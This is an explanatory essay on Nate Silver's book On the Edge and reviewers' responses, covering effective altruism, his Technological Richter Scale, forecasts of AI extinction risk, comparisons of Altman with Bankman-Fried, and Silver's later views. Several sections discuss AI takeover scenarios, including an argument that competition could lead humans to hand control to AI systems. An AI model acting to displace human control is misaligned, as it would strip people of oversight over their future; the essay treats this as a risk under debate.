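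One way to sustain cooperation is for people to meet repeatedly and help only those who helped them last time. With these numbers, this can work if there is at least a one in three chance of another round. But a family that receives a malaria net can't repay the donor, so reciprocity doesn't sustain the kind of giving that effective altruists favour.

Still, game theory alone isn't enough to make the argument. The numbers in the table measure what each player gets, but an altruist who cares about the total will always prefer to help, because helping raises it by 2 whatever the other person does. Players' goals in game theory don't have to be selfish. Silver also has to claim that altruists will lose resources or members faster than they replace them. That might be true of people who give away everything, but it's much less obvious for a movement whose members give 10% of a good salary and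 persuade others to join. Silver told Wiblin that giving 10% was not a bad idea.

Silver had a better argument about exploitation. In a world of 8 billion people, he said, someone will exploit any weakness you leave open. If banks expect the government to rescue them, some will eventually count on the rescue and take bigger risks. A movement that trusts strangers is plausibly vulnerable in the same way, as SBF showed. But the remedy is to check up on donors and colleagues, which an impartial altruist has every reason to do. It doesn't follow that people should be somewhat partial towards their own group, as Silver also claims. Such partiality might even make things worse, since SBF was a member of the group.

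When 80,000 Hours announced the interview to effective altruists online, one commenter objected that Silver wasn't using the concepts of formal game theory correctly. The commenter gave no example, but there is one in the interview, where Silver told Wiblin that rule utilitarianism amounts to "solving for the equilibrium". In an equilibrium, nobody can do better by changing their own choice alone. A rule utilitarian instead asks which rule would have the best results if people followed it. In the table, the best rule is for both people to help, but the equilibrium for self-interested players is for both to keep. Silver used the idea correctly elsewhere, when he explained that someone who always plays rock will lose to paper, so the equilibrium in rock, paper, scissors is to choose each a third of the time at random.

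Only one other reader commented on the announcement, and wanted to hear more about Silver's plan to divide the movement into colour-coded teams. Readers of Mowshowitz's review on LessWrong commented on his use of the phrase "Hegelian dialectic" and on flipping coins to settle close decisions.

### What would Silver do differently?

Wiblin asked Silver whether anyone was doing philanthropy better than Open Philanthropy, a major funder of effective altruist causes, or giving better career advice than 80,000 Hours. Silver couldn't name a group that was clearly better and thought there was "probably a pretty big gap", though he called the Gates Foundation very rigorous. He also warned that as the easy wins run out and the remaining opportunities get smaller, a small error in a model can make a loss look like a gain. But he thought Open Philanthropy's giving was probably still doing a lot of good.

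Wiblin then asked Silver what he would do with $10 billion and a research team. Silver suggested climate groups that could stay out of progressive politics, research on economic history, backups of important data, and more efficient government. He wondered, for instance, why a subway station costs 20 times more in New York than in Paris.

Wiblin replied that people were already trying to build such climate groups, and that Open Philanthropy funded work on the sort of problem the subway represents and had once tried to fund research on long-run history. But he had hardly heard effective altruists discuss civil service reform and didn't know of anyone funding long-term data storage. Silver's list was therefore closer to the movement's existing work than he seemed to realise, though he did find some gaps.

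Silver's main proposal was to split the movement up, much as Standard Oil was broken up. He suggested separate American and Oxford branches, or separate organisations for philanthropy and existential risk, perhaps with one big conference a year. Wiblin challenged his description of effective altruists as reserved and concerned with public relations, to which a friend of Wiblin's had responded, "I wish that were true." Wiblin saw some truth in the contrast with rationalists, but explained that effective altruists avoid side controversies to protect their credibility on the problems they care most about. Silver answered that the movement could have colour-coded teams, with one worrying about its image while another took up free speech.

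Wiblin partly agreed. He said some people had thought 15 years earlier that the movement was trying to fit too much under one name, and he rather wished it had split into more camps. Outsiders couldn't tell whether they were dealing with "the poverty people" or "the AI people". Separate names might also have spared the poverty charities some of the embarrassment over FTX, though they wouldn't have protected any team that depended on SBF's money.

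## Did the book describe the debate over AI risk accurately?

Silver mostly got the technology right. Mowshowitz, who writes about AI every week, found no errors in the technical passages of the AI chapters. But he thought Silver cut the argument about danger short and followed Altman's version of OpenAI's history too closely. McCluskey objected to the phrase "scientific consensus" and to Silver's account of forecasters who couldn't get along. Both reviewers praised the Technological Richter Scale.

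### The Technological Richter Scale

Silver based it on the scale for earthquakes that the physicist Charles Richter created in 1935. An invention that scores 7 has ten times the impact of one that scores 6, and 6s come along about ten times as often as 7s. (Silver says a magnitude 7 earthquake is ten times more powerful than a magnitude 6. That is right for the size of the shaking, but the energy released goes up about 32 times. His own scale doesn't depend on this.)

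A 1 on the scale is a half-formed thought in the shower, and a 2 is a slightly better way to brine a chicken that only your family knows about. A 5 is a product that matters within its category, such as Cool Ranch Doritos. The upper half of the scale is the part relevant to AI.

| Score | Meaning | Silver's examples |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Among the leading technologies of the year | Post-it notes, the VCR |
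| 7 | Among the leading inventions of the decade | Credit cards, social media |
| 8 | A candidate for technology of the century | Cars, electricity, the internet |
| 9 | Among the most important inventions of all time | Fire, the wheel, the printing press, nuclear weapons |
| 10 | The start of a new epoch for the planet | AI taking over humanity's dominant position |

McCluskey writes that sceptics expect AI to reach 8 at most this century, which would make it the most important invention since the internet. Worriers expect something more like a 10, the biggest event since humans became the dominant species, so the two sides are a factor of 100 apart. McCluskey adds that almost nobody expects AI to land between 8.5 and 9.5 over the next few decades. Mowshowitz also finds that range hard to imagine, since an AI that reached 9 could probably help build one that reached 10.

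Mowshowitz and McCluskey liked the scale because it shows that many arguments about how dangerous AI is are really about how capable it will become. Silver's chart gives AI even odds of turning out very well or very badly if it reaches 10. Suppose two people accept those odds and see no serious danger below 10. If one thinks AI has a 90% chance of reaching 10, that person should put the risk of a very bad outcome at 45%. If the other thinks the chance is 4%, the estimate falls to 2%. Mowshowitz wishes more sceptics would say that they expect an 8 and would be very worried about anything above 9, so that people could argue about which level AI will reach.

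Some sceptics come close to this. *AI as Normal Technology*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, describes AI as a normal technology and argues against treating it as something like a separate species. Its examples of normal technologies include electricity and the internet, both of which Silver puts at 8.

The usual reason for expecting AI to stop there is that its abilities would soon level off. That reason looks much weaker in late 2026. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic's model Claude and Levent Alpoge have proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. The scale measures impact on the world, so a proof doesn't make AI a 10, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI was already near its limit in 2024.

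The scale is less useful to people who agree that AI will reach 10. Mowshowitz thinks the odds at that point are worse than Silver's 50/50. In the futures he imagines where humanity survives, at least one thing, and usually several, went much better than he expects. A reader replied that Paul Christiano and Carl Shulman, who have both thought seriously about transformative AI, see a decent chance that it will go well, and that Mowshowitz hadn't represented their reasons fairly.

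The scores are also matters of opinion. Silver puts the blockchain, the technology behind cryptocurrencies, in the 7s with credit cards. Mowshowitz ran online polls that compared it with various technologies in the 6s, and it lost so badly that he rated it a low 6 at best.

### What did the argument about danger leave out?

Mowshowitz found the discussion of existential risk "extremely abrupt and cut off", unlike the rest of the book. Silver spent much longer on the danger of stagnation. Mowshowitz could see why Silver kept the existential risk discussion short, since the book was already long and the arguments need a lot of background. He called Silver's overall position "incomplete but eminently reasonable".

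A fuller chapter would need to cover arguments like Mowshowitz's own, which has two stages. First, developers have to get AI systems to do what people want, a problem known as alignment. He thinks this is probably very difficult, but Yudkowsky thinks it is closer to impossible.

The second stage assumes that they succeed and everyone has a very capable AI that follows instructions. A company that lets its AI run things will beat one that waits for human managers to approve each decision, so the slower company has to hand over control as well or go out of business. Countries face the same pressure. Humans could lose control of the future this way even if no AI disobeyed instructions. Mowshowitz says most people who expect alignment to work don't deal with this problem.

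The reader who brought up Christiano and Shulman thought he was too confident about the second stage. The reader argued that AI systems that follow instructions could also advise governments and companies on how to cope with competition, or help them make verifiable agreements. These systems would provide almost unlimited cheap intellectual work, which could make people enormously richer. The reader didn't think either outcome was the default, and wanted to know exactly who would be competing and for what.

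This matters for Silver's case against stopping. Developers might be able to fix AI that disobeys as they go along, but if competition is also a danger, someone will have to change the conditions under which companies and countries compete. That takes time, which is a reason to go more slowly even if stopping altogether would mean giving up too much. In 2024, Mowshowitz had little hope that humanity would decline to build such a technology, but he thought people should consider postponing it until they were ready. Silver's objection to stopping doesn't rule out a delay.

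### Is there a scientific consensus?

Fortune quotes Silver's claim that people who dismiss concerns about AI are "ignorant of the scientific consensus". He also calls them ignorant of humanity's urge to push technology to the edge, and he sees no clear exceptions to that urge in history.

McCluskey thinks "consensus" might be too strong. Experts disagree about how likely AI is to go rogue and what that would look like, and some don't agree that it would be bad for AI to replace humanity. But he says experts have reacted very differently to AI than to any earlier innovation. He is disturbed that highly competent people disagree so much about the key forecasts.

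The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament measured that disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters, who had excellent records in earlier forecasting competitions, and 80 experts on AI and other threats. Participants first made their forecasts alone. They could then revise them as they worked in teams from their own group, then in mixed teams, and finally read another team's arguments.

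According to the institute's 2023 report, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The AI experts put the chance of AI causing a catastrophe that killed more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period at 12%, and the superforecasters put it at about 2%. Months of discussion did little to narrow these differences.

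McCluskey is therefore right that there was no consensus on the size of the risk, but Silver's conclusion doesn't depend on one. Even the superforecasters' estimate of a 0.38% chance of extinction means about 30 million expected deaths in a world of 8 billion people. Someone who thinks in expected values, as Silver does, can't dismiss a risk that large.

The two sides' failure to agree may also explain why Silver thought they had got on badly, but McCluskey disputes that they did. Everyone who argued about AI seemed sane and reasonably competent to McCluskey, and they disagreed about only a few factual claims, though very important ones. Their relationship reminded him of Silver's observation that competing venture capitalists are often friends.

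He was frustrated by the evidence the other forecasters focused on, but he conceded that a good forecaster must not let other people decide which evidence matters. His own forecast, that AI would pass 9.5 on Silver's scale in about a decade, rested mostly on many small observations he had made while using it. He could have turned these into numbers, but he thought sceptics would in turn suspect him of choosing the numbers to fit his conclusion. People can easily continue to disagree widely for reasons like these without disliking each other.

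By late 2026 some people were publicly giving much higher numbers. In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economist and journalist Harford (2026) writes that the term has suddenly become mainstream. He cites Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, who put the chance of AI killing all humans above 10%. Harford suggests that p(doom) is what people make up when they can't keep all the parts of the problem in their heads. The tournament partly counters this, because its participants had to explain their numbers to people who disagreed. But an eightfold gap remained after months of explaining, which is some evidence for his view.

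### Is Altman like Bankman-Fried?

Silver compares Altman with SBF partly as a warning. In a passage that Fortune quotes, he says that if someone from the River could do so much damage with a crypto exchange, readers should imagine such a person in charge of AI.

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Wiblin pointed out two differences between Altman and SBF. Altman has stated the danger of AI openly, and the public will share in the gains if it goes well. FTX's customers didn't know that SBF was gambling with their deposits and had no share in his winnings.

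Those differences are real, but telling people about a bet doesn't let them refuse it. A customer who had known what SBF was doing could have withdrawn their money, whereas nobody can opt out of the risk if OpenAI builds a dangerous AI. The first difference also depends on how far people can trust what Altman tells them, so the history of OpenAI is relevant.

Mowshowitz was disappointed that Silver was "essentially buying Altman's party line" on that history. In *OpenAI #16*, he later quoted a long account of a dispute between Altman and Dario Amodei, who has since left OpenAI and now runs Anthropic. According to the account, OpenAI had promised to stop competing with any safety-minded rival that came close to building human-level AI first, and to help it instead. While OpenAI was negotiating an investment from Microsoft, Amodei gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands, the first of which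 was to keep this "merge-and-assist" promise. Altman agreed, but as the deal was closing, Amodei discovered a new provision that allowed Microsoft to block any merger, which would have made the promise nearly worthless. Mowshowitz thinks this is an important part of why Amodei left.

According to the same account, Altman had told Greg Brockman and another colleague that he would step down if they both asked him to. Brockman called the arrangement informal. The board was alarmed when it later learned of this, because its chief executive had in effect appointed a second board.

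The biggest dispute is about why OpenAI's board fired Altman in November 2023. The board said only that he had not been "consistently candid", and he was soon back in charge. One popular theory was that effective altruists had plotted against him. Transformer's review of *The Optimist* and *Empire of AI*, two 2025 books about Altman and OpenAI, says that together they settle the question. The books portray a leader with a habit of dishonesty and manipulation who frightened his own executives. Mowshowitz similarly concluded from the testimony of Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who sat on the board, that the firing was mainly about personalities and Altman's dishonesty.

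Much of this evidence came out after Silver had finished the book, so he can't be blamed for leaving it out, but it weakens his comparison. Silver was mainly interested in which of the two men was better at weighing risks. If these accounts of Altman are accurate, whether the people around him can rely on what he says matters at least as much. Someone can warn the public about AI in general and still mislead colleagues about a particular safeguard.

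Wiblin's second difference has also become harder to defend. OpenAI began as a nonprofit meant to develop AI for everyone's benefit, but in 2025 it finished converting into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. Mowshowitz called this potentially the largest theft in human history, because he thought the nonprofit was giving up far too much of its claim on future profits. The public can still gain from better medicine or cheaper services, but investors will get more of the money than the original arrangement allowed. This is still very different from FTX, where SBF took his customers' money.

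### What has Silver said since?

Silver had already raised his p(doom) in the paperback's preface. Later in 2025, he and Maria Konnikova, his co-host on the podcast *Risky Business*, interviewed Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky. Pushkin, the podcast's publisher, says Soares is so convinced that superintelligent AI would destroy humanity that he wants a complete stop to AI development. Silver had rejected that option in *On the Edge*. The hosts asked Soares how he had reached his conclusion and what everyone else was missing. Pushkin concedes that his view may feel extreme while the media were talking about an AI bubble about to burst.

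A year later, Silver sounded much closer to the people worried about AI risk. In his newsletter of 24 November 2026, he called the situation "increasingly unhinged" and said it was "insane" that OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies were racing to build self-improving AI without a confident plan for controlling it, let alone aligning it with human interests.

This doesn't necessarily contradict the book, since Silver can object to a race without a plan and still believe that humanity should develop AI eventually. But the emphasis is very different. In 2024 he wrote at length about what the world would lose if AI stopped, and compared Altman favourably with SBF as a judge of risk. Now he criticises OpenAI together with Anthropic, the company that Amodei went on to run. Even a chief executive who weighs risks well may feel unable to slow down while competitors keep going, which is close to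 Mowshowitz's worry in the second stage of his argument.

Silver has also become more critical of how the River talks to everyone else. The book faulted the Village for ignoring the risks of AI. More recently, in *Why does everyone hate data centers?*, Silver remarked on how out of touch Silicon Valley had become with the rest of the country's concerns. He was introducing a conversation with Jasmine Sun, who had just returned from a reporting trip to the Midwest. He added footnotes to the transcript to explain the terminology, because he thinks much of what people in Silicon Valley say about AI policy doesn't come across to outsiders.
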